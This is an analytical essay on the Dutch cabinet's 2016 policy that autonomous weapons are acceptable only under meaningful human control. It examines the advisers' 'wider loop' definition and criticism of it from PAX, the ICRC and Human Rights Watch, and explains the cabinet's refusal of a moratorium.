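# The Dutch cabinet's 2016 policy on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

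## What were the cabinet and its advisers asked to decide?

On 4 March 2016 the Dutch ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence, Bert Koenders and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that the cabinet would accept autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control (*Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2016). They rejected in advance the development and use of "fully autonomous" weapons, which lack that control and so, in their view, cannot comply with international law. They declined to support a moratorium, an agreed suspension of development and use, because they thought it unachievable at the time.

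An autonomous weapon, in the loosest sense, finds and attacks targets on its own after someone has switched it on. Weapons have had this ability since at least the Second World War. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the Advisory Council on International Affairs report behind the cabinet's letter, describes a German torpedo from that war that ran for 400 metres, switched on a set of microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. The new prospect in the 2010s was that advances in robotics and artificial intelligence would extend this ability to weapons that target people in places where civilians live. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain and take precautions, and nobody knew whether a machine could reliably meet those duties. Some people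 also held, on moral grounds, that a machine should never make the choice to kill, even when the killing would be lawful.

### The pressure for a decision

The call for a moratorium came from Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he urged every state to halt at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on an international framework. He defined these as robotic weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments able to build such weapons said they did not envisage using them. Heyns gave these assurances little weight because armed forces had also used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance at first, then armed them once they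 expected an advantage from doing so.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013, two weeks after Heyns completed his report. The campaign, which describes its beginnings in *Consensus*, was a coalition led by nine non-governmental organisations, and its members wanted a preventive ban. On 30 May Heyns presented his findings to the UN Human Rights Council. The British campaign group Article 36 wrote in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

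That autumn, Bram van Ojik of the green party GroenLinks raised Heyns's call in the Dutch parliament's defence budget debate. Hennis-Plasschaert replied on 26 November 2013, in a letter that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published as *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2013). She wrote that the armed forces were not working on autonomous weapons and had no plans to, and that existing law applied to such weapons in full. That law includes the duty to check every new weapon against international law, under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the Netherlands had had a committee for such reviews since 1978. She welcomed Heyns's recommendations on legal review and offered to share the Dutch experience with other countries. She did not directly answer the call for a moratorium, but observed that military and civilian robotics are hard to separate, that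 clear definitions were missing, and that more thought was desirable. A week later the lower house voted down a motion by Van Ojik on autonomous robot weapons, with six parties in favour and the rest against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming aangehouden motie begroting Defensie*, 2013).

The international discussion then moved to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states meet in Geneva to restrict particular weapons. Experts from many countries met there informally in May 2014 and April 2015 but could not agree even on what an autonomous weapon is. Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and by the 2014 meeting it was a major theme, as the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) reported in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Some used it to mean designing and using weapons so that they stay within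 existing law. Others wanted a separate test that could make a weapon illegal even if its users could obey every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase risked becoming a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, issued an open letter in which over a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 20,000 people eventually signed it, including nearly 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics. When the letter appeared, the Dutch ministers had already asked for advice on what "meaningful human control" should mean.

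### The request and the report

Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert had put their questions on 7 April 2015, days before the second Geneva meeting, to two standing bodies. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development cooperation. The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) advises on questions of international law. The ministers asked, in substance:

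1. What can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions within weapons, do for armed forces now and in the future?
2. How might such weapons change who answers for their use, and can meaningful human control, or some other concept, help?
3. The CAVV had said in 2013, in a report on armed drones, that the same legal framework governs every weapon, autonomous or not. Does the new debate give reason to amend that position?
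4. What do the advisers think of Heyns's call for a moratorium?
5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

The ministers themselves supplied the term "meaningful human control". They noted that a consensus on introducing it seemed to be emerging in Geneva, but that opinions differed widely on what it meant.

A joint committee of eight, chaired by the retired lieutenant-general Marcel Urlings, prepared the answer. It consulted an ethicist from Delft, a sensor researcher, a professor of artificial intelligence and Miriam Struyk of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that would later criticise the result. The committee concentrated on the next ten years because the technology was moving so fast. The AIV adopted the report on 2 October 2015 and the CAVV on 12 October. Koenders (2015) sent it to parliament on 30 October with the letter *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse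 Zaken*. He added that the cabinet's response would also cover a Human Rights Watch report on accountability, as members of parliament had asked in April.

### In, on and out of the loop

The advisers began with a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and attacking it. Only a weapon that performs both by itself could count as "autonomous". A weapon can steer, refuel or land itself without raising much concern. Writers on the subject usually classify weapons by the role a person plays in selecting and attacking targets.

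With a human *in the loop*, a person selects the target or the specific group of targets, and the weapon carries out the attack. Most guided munitions work this way. Operators can give some of them a new target in flight. A "fire-and-forget" missile can't be redirected, but it still counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose its target.

With a human *on the loop*, the weapon picks individual targets itself while an operator watches and can intervene. The Dutch armed forces have two such systems. Goalkeeper is a ship-based gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Their crews let them run more automatically when the threat is greater and there is less time to react. The advisers acknowledged that an engagement can be over too quickly for the operator to prevent a wrong one, although the operator can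 shut the system down afterwards. In written answers of May 2016, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the cabinet likewise said that both systems can operate very autonomously, depending on the situation, under their operators' supervision.

When a human is *out of the loop*, the weapon searches a set area for a set time and attacks whatever matches its criteria. People know what type of target it will strike but not which one, and they cannot call off the attack. Few such weapons existed in 2015. The advisers' main example was the Israeli Harpy, which seeks radar installations.

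### What the advisers did with these terms

The advisers' working definition of an autonomous weapon covers only the out-of-the-loop kind. People decide to deploy such a weapon, but it then selects and attacks targets that match preset characteristics, and people can no longer stop the attack. Goalkeeper and Patriot therefore fall outside the definition. The advisers presented their wording as reflecting definitions already in use, including Heyns's. But Heyns's definition has no clause about whether anyone can stop the attack, and he argued that an operator who can override a weapon in theory but not in practice is in effect out of the loop. On that view, the supervision of a very fast defensive system needs a closer look than the Dutch definition requires.

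The definition also includes the human decision to deploy the weapon, so a person is always involved. This led the advisers to prefer a wide sense of the word "loop", which covers the whole targeting process, from setting the objective to assessing the attack afterwards. In the narrow sense, the loop covers only the critical functions, which an autonomous weapon performs by itself. In the wider loop, people decide what type of target the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long. On this account, the weapon makes no decisions and only applies human-written rules to signals from its sensors.

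The decision comes earlier with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle, because the commander makes it when activating the weapon rather than when the weapon fires. The commander therefore has to know beforehand how likely the system is to misread its sensors and whether its settings could let it attack the wrong objects. If the weapon does not suit the situation, the commander should not use it.

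Heyns had used the expression "wider loop" in 2013, before the Dutch did, for the people who program a robot's goals and decide to activate it. He acknowledged that humans would remain in that loop but still called for a moratorium. The disagreement was over how much protection this kind of human involvement gives.

### Three components of control

The ministers had also asked whether some concept other than meaningful human control might serve. The advisers considered two and found both too thin. "Judgment" suggested supervision to them more than control, and "predictability" captured only part of what a commander needs. They kept the phrase from Geneva and took its content from Horowitz and Scharre. Meaningful human control requires at least that:

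- people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of a weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that force stays within international law;
- the weapon's design, realistic testing and the training of its users ensure that people deploy it judiciously.

An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, has no meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have meaningful control, even though the pilot knows about the target only from sensors and computers. Meaningful control does not require seeing the target or having perfect information.

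In the original, the third component includes the phrase "effective control over the use of the weapon", while the English text of the Dutch report refers to judicious deployment. The difference may only be due to translation, but the report's wording fits an approach that places control in the decision to deploy.

Horowitz and Scharre drew their list of the components of meaningful human control from the statements of its advocates and from the way armed forces use weapons today. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told the Geneva meeting in April 2015 that the components helped to explain control over weapons that are not autonomous. CNAS (2015) expressly left open whether the concept was useful or necessary, and whether states should adopt it. The Dutch advisers turned this description of existing practice into a condition for using a new class of weapon. That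 was reasonable to try, but the list came with no evidence that it would be enough for weapons that nobody can call back.

### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

The advisers reserved the term "fully autonomous" for a weapon beyond their working definition, one that formulates its own objective, chooses the time and place of its deployment and follows rules it has learned or made for itself. People would be "beyond the wider loop". The advisers thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a weapon within the next few decades, and they could not see why a state would want one. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert repeated both judgments before rejecting these weapons in advance. If the advisers were right, the cabinet gave up very little by rejecting them.

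The ministers used the term slightly more broadly, for weapons without *meaningful* human control in the wider loop. This could in principle include a weapon that people deploy without knowing what they are doing.

Human Rights Watch defined the same term differently in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on accountability written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Parliament wanted a response to the report, and the ministers quoted its definition, which covers every out-of-the-loop weapon and any supervised weapon with so little supervision that it is effectively out of the loop.

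| Type of weapon | Dutch usage | Human Rights Watch usage |
|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises it and has a real chance to intervene | Not an autonomous weapon | Not fully autonomous |
| An operator supervises it but has almost no chance to intervene in time | Not an autonomous weapon while the operator can still halt it | Fully autonomous |
| Nobody can stop the attack, but people deployed the weapon after an informed assessment | Autonomous, and acceptable where its use is lawful | Fully autonomous |
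| It sets its own objective and decides when and where to attack | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |

The cabinet and Human Rights Watch used similar language, which made their disagreement easy to miss. *Mind the Gap*, quoted by Digital Trends in *UN told to ban killer robots before they become a reality*, opens by describing fully autonomous weapons as able to select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", a description the cabinet could have accepted. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert wrote that the cabinet, like Human Rights Watch, wanted autonomous weapons under human control at all times. But Human Rights Watch wanted to ban weapons that cannot be stopped once released, while the ministers applied the advisers' definition, under which a commander who releases such a weapon after a proper assessment is still in control and answerable for what it does.

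## What did the cabinet count as meaningful human control, and did its critics accept it?

The cabinet gave its plainest account of the rule on 30 May 2016, almost three months after the March letter, when ministers answered written questions from parliament. Five parties had submitted the questions on 22 April in a written consultation held by the foreign affairs committee of the lower house (Tweede Kamer). The house published the questions together with the ministers' numbered answers.

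The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether people still needed any control once a weapon was in use. In answer 4 the cabinet said that the targeting process must be under meaningful human control at all times. But it said a weapon may "in principle" select and attack targets autonomously if its use is lawful and people have sufficient control in the phases before and after these critical functions. The cabinet reasoned that people would have programmed the target's characteristics and weighed the decision to deploy the weapon, and would stay involved in evaluating the result.

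The cabinet did not define "sufficient". In answer 3, its fullest account of what people must do, it described NATO's procedure for choosing and attacking targets.

### Six phases and one weapon

The advisers took NATO's six targeting phases from *NATO's targeting process* (2015), a paper by the Amsterdam legal researcher Mark Roorda. He argued that a machine does not have to be able to tell soldiers from civilians or calculate proportionality itself. The Advisory Council on International Affairs likewise held that people can make those assessments during the targeting process.

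Neither the advisers nor the ministers applied all six phases to a particular weapon. As an illustration only, the table below applies them to the Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon that the Netherlands did not own.

| Phase | What people decide | An imagined Harpy mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | What the operation should achieve within its mandate and the law | Commanders want to weaken the enemy's air defences |
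| 2. Target development and prioritisation | What counts as a lawful target, and what nobody may strike, such as hospitals and embassies | Staff list the air-defence radars as targets and a nearby airport's radar as off limits |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapons suit the targets, and what risks they bring | Staff check whether the Harpy can tell the military radars from the airport's |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and which weapon to assign | The commander studies an estimate of the harm to people near the radars and assigns the Harpy |
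| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The detailed plan, including precautions and allowance for unexpected events | Planners fix the search area, the time limit and the target criteria. **At the end of this phase an operator activates the Harpy** |
| *Between activation and impact* | *Nothing. Nobody can stop the attack* | *The Harpy searches, selects a radar and strikes it* |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack worked, what harm it did and whether it was lawful | Analysts establish what the Harpy hit and report any civilian casualties |

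People make many decisions before they activate the weapon. If the radars are in an uninhabited area, those decisions settle nearly everything that matters legally, leaving open only which radar the weapon strikes and when. The cabinet's rule is most convincing in cases like this.

However, attackers still have a legal duty after activation to suspend or cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is no longer lawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The advisers expected that for at least ten years autonomous weapons would be unable to make these assessments in the vast majority of cases. If the Harpy's operators learned during its search that the attack had become unlawful, they could not call it off, and the weapon could not detect the problem itself.

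The assessment in phase 6 cannot fill that gap, because it comes too late to control the attack. It can improve the next mission and help establish who was responsible for a mistake.

### A tank drives into town

PAX, which the advisers had consulted, criticised this part of the policy from the start. In its response to the advisers' report, PAX (2015) called the loop a "loophole". It argued that the advisers had stretched the word "loop" to cover the whole targeting process, and so placed human control too early to be meaningful when the weapon selects and attacks. PAX thought the report left readers feeling that the problem had simply been defined away.

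After the cabinet adopted the advice, PAX returned to the point in *Killer robots*, a policy brief of April 2016. The brief describes an autonomous weapon already on its way to a lawful target, an enemy tank. The tank might then drive into a populated area, fleeing civilians might arrive beside it, or the enemy soldiers might surrender, after which nobody may attack them. In each case the attack was lawful when the commander launched it but becomes unlawful before the weapon strikes.

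D66, a social-liberal party, asked the cabinet to respond to this criticism. In answer 8 the cabinet said that a commander must consider beforehand whether there are enough safeguards to minimize the risk to civilians, even in rapidly changing circumstances. In answer 5, to the SP, it said that a commander who judges a weapon unsuitable because the situation may change does not deploy it. The cabinet accepted that this left only a "very limited" number of scenarios in which such a weapon could be used lawfully, given the technology of the time.

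That answers the first two examples. Commanders know that tanks move and civilians flee, so a commander who attacks tanks near a town with a weapon that cannot be stopped after launch breaks the cabinet's rule by launching it.

Surrender is a harder case, because soldiers can surrender anywhere, including in a desert with no civilians. If a foreseeable change is a reason not to deploy, the rule would exclude almost any weapon that searches for people over a long period and cannot be stopped once deployed. The cabinet did not draw that conclusion or mention surrender in its answers. The advisers had written that no weapon in the foreseeable future could distinguish a fighting soldier from one who had surrendered. Yet they also described a South Korean sentry gun, used in a border zone closed to civilians, that recognises raised arms.

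Some changes will surprise even a careful commander. The advisers had considered a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants autonomous weapons banned. Under that standard, a commander must be able to notice and react to any change since the attack was planned, and must have a quick way to abort it. The advisers objected that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons can be called back. Their objection is fair for a projectile that lands within moments, but much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because the target has hours to move.

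PAX also asked who would decide whether a weapon may search one street, a city or a whole country, whether it may do so for an hour or a month, and whether its target is everyone in uniform or every man over sixteen. The advisers had named much the same variables and agreed that control becomes harder as a weapon's task, range and running time grow. They borrowed an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape attacks a school bus. But neither the advisers nor the cabinet set any upper limits.

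The SP asked the ministers where meaningful control ends, with an example if necessary. In answer 5, the cabinet replied that it could give no exact boundary because every situation is different, and it offered no example. Humanitarian law similarly relies on judgement, since it forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number. But the cabinet wanted this concept to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and a state trying to follow the Dutch rule could not have worked out from these answers whether a search lasting a day was too long.

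Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called the Dutch approach overly permissive and largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which turn up while an operation is under way. Staff can approve a *type* of target in advance, such as a radar, but they cannot study the surroundings of one that nobody yet knows about. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the approach especially problematic where civilians are present, but they also rejected a single strict protocol for every weapon and every use.

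### Must someone be able to intervene?

The parties' other questions were mostly about the moment of attack. GroenLinks wanted people to be at least "on the loop", able to watch the weapon and stop it, and therefore favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The SP asked whether the ministers agreed that human control at the moment of selection and attack was crucial. D66 pointed out that military planners may work from incomplete or false intelligence, and asked whether people must always be able to intervene after launch.

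The cabinet said no to both the SP and D66. In answer 6, it told the SP that some existing weapons could already select and attack targets themselves, and that the important things were careful judgement beforehand and a commander who could account for it afterwards. In answer 10, it told D66 that the cabinet's definition of an autonomous weapon under meaningful control assumed that nobody could intervene after launch. The legal review of a new weapon would have to examine especially closely whether there was still human control in the wider loop.

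In these answers, the cabinet states its position clearly but hardly defends it. The existence of a few such weapons shows that some armed forces accept them, which the SP had not disputed. A definition can establish which weapons are under discussion but not whether they are acceptable. The cabinet did not reply to D66's point about intelligence, which exposes a real weakness. If staff wrongly list a building as military in phase 2, the error can pass through every later phase, and nobody can correct it after activation.

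The cabinet could have made a better case from its advisers' report. Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they can work where communication is difficult or impossible, and requiring that someone always be able to stop them would remove that advantage. Supervising a very fast defensive system can also achieve little in practice, so keeping a human "on the loop" would not always give GroenLinks the protection it wanted. But being able to call back a slow weapon that is searching a wide area could make a big difference.

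The Labour party (PvdA), which was part of the governing coalition, doubted the concept itself. It asked whether "autonomous" simply meant "without meaningful human control", and whether adding the wider loop to the three usual categories created too much room. It also asked the ministers to reflect on whether people needed a more direct influence. In answer 3 the cabinet described the targeting phases again, said that states should discuss the meaning of the wider loop in Geneva, and acknowledged that its working definition might not be final. D66 asked for an extensive explanation of why the wider loop was an adequate safeguard. The cabinet referred it to answer 3, which described how this form of control worked but did not explain why it was enough.

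The SP raised the moral question of whether the cabinet's view left room to hand the decision to kill to a machine. The cabinet said in answer 5 that it left no room to hand over that decision "fully", a word the SP had not used. By adding it, the cabinet could answer no while still accepting that a machine would choose the individual target and the moment of attack.

GroenLinks asked about weapons that attack repeatedly, and whether a whole war might one day be fought using a preset targeting process, with evaluation only afterwards. The cabinet replied that it could not imagine this. In answer 13, it said that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from several attacks by several weapons, and that every attack must be under meaningful human control.

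This may be the strictest sentence in the consultation, but the cabinet did not say whether it requires a human assessment for each strike or only for each launch. The Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so one launch means one attack. But another weapon might make ten strikes over a day after a single launch. If each strike needs its own assessment, the weapon has to stop and wait after every one, and people regain much of the control that PAX wanted. If one assessment at launch covers all ten, the sentence adds little to the original rule. The advisers had noted that, for proportionality, the law treats a series of directly related attacks as a single attack, which would make the looser reading easier to defend.

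### The Red Cross's doubt

Both sides appealed to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law. In 2015 the ICRC observed that states broadly agreed on the need for human control over the critical functions, and it asked them to work out at which stages people must exercise it: programming, deployment or the selection and attack of targets. PAX overstated this position when it wrote that the ministers were ignoring the ICRC's advice to keep control over those functions.

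A year later the ICRC was still undecided. Its statement to the Geneva meeting of 11 April, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), said it was unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control while the weapon was operating. The Dutch rule assumes that it can. A longer paper of the same date, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), explains the concern. Some loitering munitions search large areas for long periods, and the more freely a weapon moves, the harder it is to predict when and where it will attack. Users who cannot predict a weapon's effects run a significant risk of breaking the law.

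GroenLinks asked the cabinet whether its definition of autonomous weapons allowed more autonomy than the ICRC advised. In answer 12 the cabinet called the two definitions comparable. One important difference is that the cabinet's definition covers only weapons whose attacks people cannot stop, while the ICRC's has no such condition. The ICRC's definition therefore includes missile-defence systems that operators can switch off, and the ICRC listed deactivation procedures among the things that seem to keep those systems under control. Experience with these systems is therefore poor evidence that a weapon nobody can switch off would be safe.

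The cabinet was right, however, that the ICRC had not said that people must always control the critical functions. The cabinet quoted the ICRC's doubt in full, said it understood the reservation, and agreed that the use of highly autonomous weapons needed limits. It said that using them in unpredictable or rapidly changing situations would carry "great risks", because the conditions of humanitarian law would be hard to meet.

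This was a partial concession, because the cabinet accepted that control before launch is enough only in narrow circumstances, but not that people might need control during the attack itself. The ICRC later moved further from the Dutch position and in 2021 recommended new, legally binding rules for autonomous weapons.

### Human dignity

PAX gave more weight to its ethical objection than to any of its practical ones. It argued that outsourcing the decision to kill means outsourcing morality, and that this harms the dignity of the people under attack, the soldiers who use the weapon and those in whose name they fight. This objection would apply even if the weapons obeyed humanitarian law perfectly, so better sensors and narrower missions cannot resolve it.

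Christof Heyns had raised a similar concern in his 2013 report to the UN. He reasoned that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, nothing can justify it, not even fewer deaths. By April 2015 he was open to a compromise. According to the advisers, he saw some promise in the idea that a person who programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited time has already assessed the attack, and so has exercised a form of human control.

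The cabinet relied on this kind of reasoning in March, when ministers Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert reported with approval the advisers' conclusion that ethical questions such as human dignity are "not problematic" as long as autonomous weapons remain under human control, because such weapons then do not differ from others in this respect. The ministers added that much of the ethics was already written into law, and that rules of engagement and military training dealt with the rest.

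D66 found it strange that the cabinet had not taken an explicit position of its own, and asked whether killing people without the direct involvement of another person can be ethically justified. The cabinet repeated in answer 21 that the questions were not problematic, because a person makes a considered decision to deploy the weapon and remains liable for it. It went a little further than in March by adding that "not problematic" does not mean "always good", and that armed forces should use highly autonomous weapons with great restraint. The cabinet wanted a public debate on the ethics of autonomy that also covered self-driving cars, health care and banking.

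With that remark the cabinet conceded that a use of force can be lawful and under control and still be wrong, but it gave no example. Its main argument assumed that a commander who approves a type of target in a certain area has made the decision to kill. PAX disputed this, holding that someone must make that decision about the particular people who are about to die. The difference is fairly small for the Harpy, which targets equipment, even if people nearby may die, but it is very large for a weapon that searches for people, because the commander never considers the individual it kills. The ICRC had asked in April what followed ethically when the target is a person, but the Dutch rule is the same for people and radars.

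GroenLinks had also asked whether a targeting process puts violence at such a distance that ethical considerations receive less attention. The advisers had pointed out that armies have killed from afar since the ancient ballista, but GroenLinks was asking about the distance a procedure creates between a decision and the death that results. The cabinet's answer did not address this.

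## Why did the cabinet refuse a moratorium and new law?

In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer in May 2016, the cabinet told parliament that Dutch diplomacy aimed to prevent anyone from ever developing or using fully autonomous weapons. But it called a moratorium, or agreed suspension, the wrong approach for the moment because it was neither technically nor politically achievable.

Part of the tension comes from different meanings of "fully autonomous" weapons. In the narrow Dutch sense, a moratorium would not have stopped any weapon that anyone was known to be building. Heyns and the campaigners wanted to suspend a much larger group, including weapons that people release and then cannot stop. The Advisory Council on International Affairs had recommended that the Dutch armed forces include such weapons, provided they stayed under control. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert agreed,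 and added that Dutch troops had to expect opponents to use autonomous weapons against them.

A moratorium in Heyns's sense would therefore have ruled out an option the cabinet wanted to keep. The ministers never described the choice this way. They wrote about a moratorium on "fully autonomous" weapons, but several of their arguments make sense only as objections to Heyns's broader moratorium.

### Ten years under human control

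The ministers accepted the Advisory Council on International Affairs' reasoning against a moratorium and new law. The council considered a moratorium undesirable because it expected people to keep deciding when and where to deploy autonomous weapons for at least ten years, and probably for several decades, so they could keep each use within the law. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from others, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can control. The council saw no reason why a weapon would break these rules merely because it was autonomous. It also regarded meaningful human control as a standard that follows from existing law and military practice, so it saw no need for a new rule.

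The forecast was fairly safe, given how the advisers defined control. If control requires only an informed decision to deploy, a weapon can do a great deal by itself afterwards and still count as controlled. The advisers conceded that artificial intelligence might eventually remove much of that control, although technical measures such as fail-safe mechanisms might strengthen it.

The advisers discussed Heyns's worry about "technology creep", in which autonomy grows by such small steps that states reach a dangerous point without noticing. Anderson and Waxman, two legal scholars whom Heyns cites, argued that gradual change makes regulation difficult. Heyns concluded that states should take stock early and regulate as the technology develops. The advisers themselves recommended more research, which is compatible with Heyns's conclusion.

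The SP asked whether the cabinet was knowingly taking the risk that weapons would outgrow the legal checks and that it would then be too late to stop them. The cabinet answered that it saw no reason for restrictive measures as long as people kept meaningful control. It expected such measures to have little effect and to harm civilian work on autonomy, for example in cars and health care. That harm is plausible if a moratorium covers research, but much less so if it covers only the use of weapons.

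The SP also feared that governments would resort to force more readily if their own soldiers were out of danger. The cabinet replied that the development of new weapons was nothing new and that what mattered was whether international law permitted them. This did not address the concern, because a government could use only lawful weapons in a war it would otherwise have avoided.

PAX also complained that the advisers and the cabinet had considered mainly how the Netherlands would use autonomous weapons, and had paid little attention to use by dictatorships, armed groups and terrorists. This is a serious gap, because the argument about desirability assumes careful commanders. But the least careful users are also the least likely to observe a moratorium.

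### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

The cabinet's view that existing law was enough also had to survive *Mind the Gap*. In that report Human Rights Watch argued that if a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, no individual can be held responsible for its mistakes, and it gave this as a reason for a ban. The Advisory Council on International Affairs replied that responsibility shifts to an earlier moment but does not disappear. It lies mainly with the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and potentially with the person who activates it. The advisers went through several cases:

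| What happens | Who could be liable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders use the weapon on purpose to commit crimes | The leaders, and the programming may help to prove their intent | Intent can be hard to prove |
| A commander accepts a substantial risk of war crimes, for instance by using the weapon in a setting it was not designed for | The commander, under national law | The International Criminal Court's statute probably does not cover recklessness |
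| A soldier commits crimes with the weapon and the commander fails to act | The soldier and the commander | The soldier may understand the weapon far better than the commander does |
| The commander acts lawfully, but a malfunction or a hacker causes an unlawful attack | The hacker, if there is one; the commander only after accepting a significant risk of failure | The risk of failure grows as weapons become more complex |

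The advisers did agree with Human Rights Watch that commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish the crimes of their subordinates, but that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot be punished. They also admitted that the International Criminal Court would have a gap in criminal liability if its statute excludes recklessness, as most scholars think it does. They considered this gap tolerable because every national legal system has some way of punishing people who knowingly accept the risk of a crime.

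Most of this reasoning does not depend on the wide definition of control. A court can ask what the person who released the weapon knew, whether or not the decision to release it counts as "meaningful control". A reckless commander would be just as liable under PAX's narrower understanding. Liability is harder to establish when a weapon malfunctions in a way that a careful commander had no reason to expect. There may then be no guilty individual, even if control includes the wider loop. The advisers answered, correctly, that the same can happen with any weapon, but they also expected the risk to grow with complexity.

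The ministers' shorter version depends much more on the definition of meaningful control. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert wrote that there is no accountability problem when people exercise meaningful control in the wider loop. Such control includes knowing enough about the weapon and its surroundings, so the claim is almost true by definition. If nobody knew enough, the weapon belonged in the "fully autonomous" category that the cabinet had already rejected. Human Rights Watch was asking about a broader class of weapons, and moving the difficult cases into a rejected category does not establish who would be accountable for them.

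Members of parliament from D66 asked whether war crimes caused by technical faults or programming errors called for extra legal safeguards. In the answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet said that existing law was sufficient as long as there was meaningful control, and that extensive testing had to ensure that control. It did not say who would be liable for a fault that testing had missed.

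The SP compared the problem with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan, whose victims had hardly any way to obtain justice. The cabinet replied that liability for a controlled autonomous weapon was no different from liability for any other weapon. This may be legally correct, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks the present arrangements already fail victims. The advisers had been more candid, writing that individuals often struggle to take a state to court and that this problem long predates autonomous weapons.

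### "A moratorium on what?"

The first practical objection was that the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military purposes. The Advisory Council on International Affairs explained that an autonomous weapon combines dual-use software with certain hardware, so it is hard to tell while the software is being developed whether it will be part of a weapon. States had also not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The advisers therefore asked, "a moratorium on what?", and the ministers repeated the question.

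The question was slightly awkward for the cabinet because it had adopted a working definition of autonomous weapons and rejected fully autonomous ones in advance, so it presumably had some idea of what it was rejecting. But it could not say exactly where meaningful human control ends. A government can use a vague boundary in its own policy because it applies the policy itself, but rival states need a clearer one to hold each other to an agreement.

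Countries also need inspections, because without them no country could trust the others to comply with an agreement. The advisers pointed out that nuclear weapons require plutonium or uranium, which inspectors can look for, while the programming languages used for autonomous weapons are available to everyone. Inspectors would need access to civilian companies as well as military ones, and the advisers doubted that many countries would accept this.

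I find this convincing for a moratorium on development.

 

A moratorium on use alone would not require inspections of software companies, although it might be hard to prove after an attack that a machine had chosen the target. The cabinet did not consider such a moratorium separately.

The last practical objection was lack of support. At the Geneva meeting of April 2015, as far as the advisers knew, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan said they would back a moratorium or a ban. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert reported this as "five of the 121" members of the CCW, though a member that had not spoken in favour was not necessarily against. Still, the CCW decides by consensus, so five supporters that did not include the United States, Russia or China were far too few.

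In May 2016 the cabinet told parliament that twelve countries thought additional restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons were necessary: Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. A state can want new restrictions, such as an extra protocol to the CCW, without wanting to suspend development, so the list does not show that support for a moratorium had risen from five to twelve in a year. The list also omits the Holy See, which had backed a moratorium or ban in 2015, so the two counts cover different groups.

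According to the same answers from the Tweede Kamer, the Netherlands was among the large majority that wanted further talks without a mandate to negotiate restrictions. The cabinet feared that starting from restrictions would damage the discussion about human control. But this position contributed to the lack of support that the cabinet gave as a reason for refusing.

GroenLinks objected that feasibility should not determine whether a moratorium is desirable. The cabinet did blur the two. When D66 asked whether the cabinet considered a moratorium desirable, it repeated that one was unfeasible and then, "put differently", said that it did not think one desirable for the next five years. A government can want an agreement that it cannot yet get, and saying so can help build support.

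GroenLinks also pointed out that states had banned chemical weapons even though chemicals have civilian uses too. The cabinet replied that the two cases were completely different. It said chemical weapons had existed for decades, relied on fairly simple equipment and materials, and mainly involved the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. Lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, consisted largely of software that is hard to subject to export controls, and drew on technology from many industries, including aviation and finance.

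These differences make a ban harder to enforce but not pointless. The chemical weapons treaty deals with dual use by looking at the purpose for which people hold a chemical, and states could in principle treat autonomy in a similar way. The claim that the weapons did not exist also applies only to the cabinet's narrow category. Elsewhere in the same answers, the cabinet accepted that some existing weapons met its working definition of an autonomous weapon.

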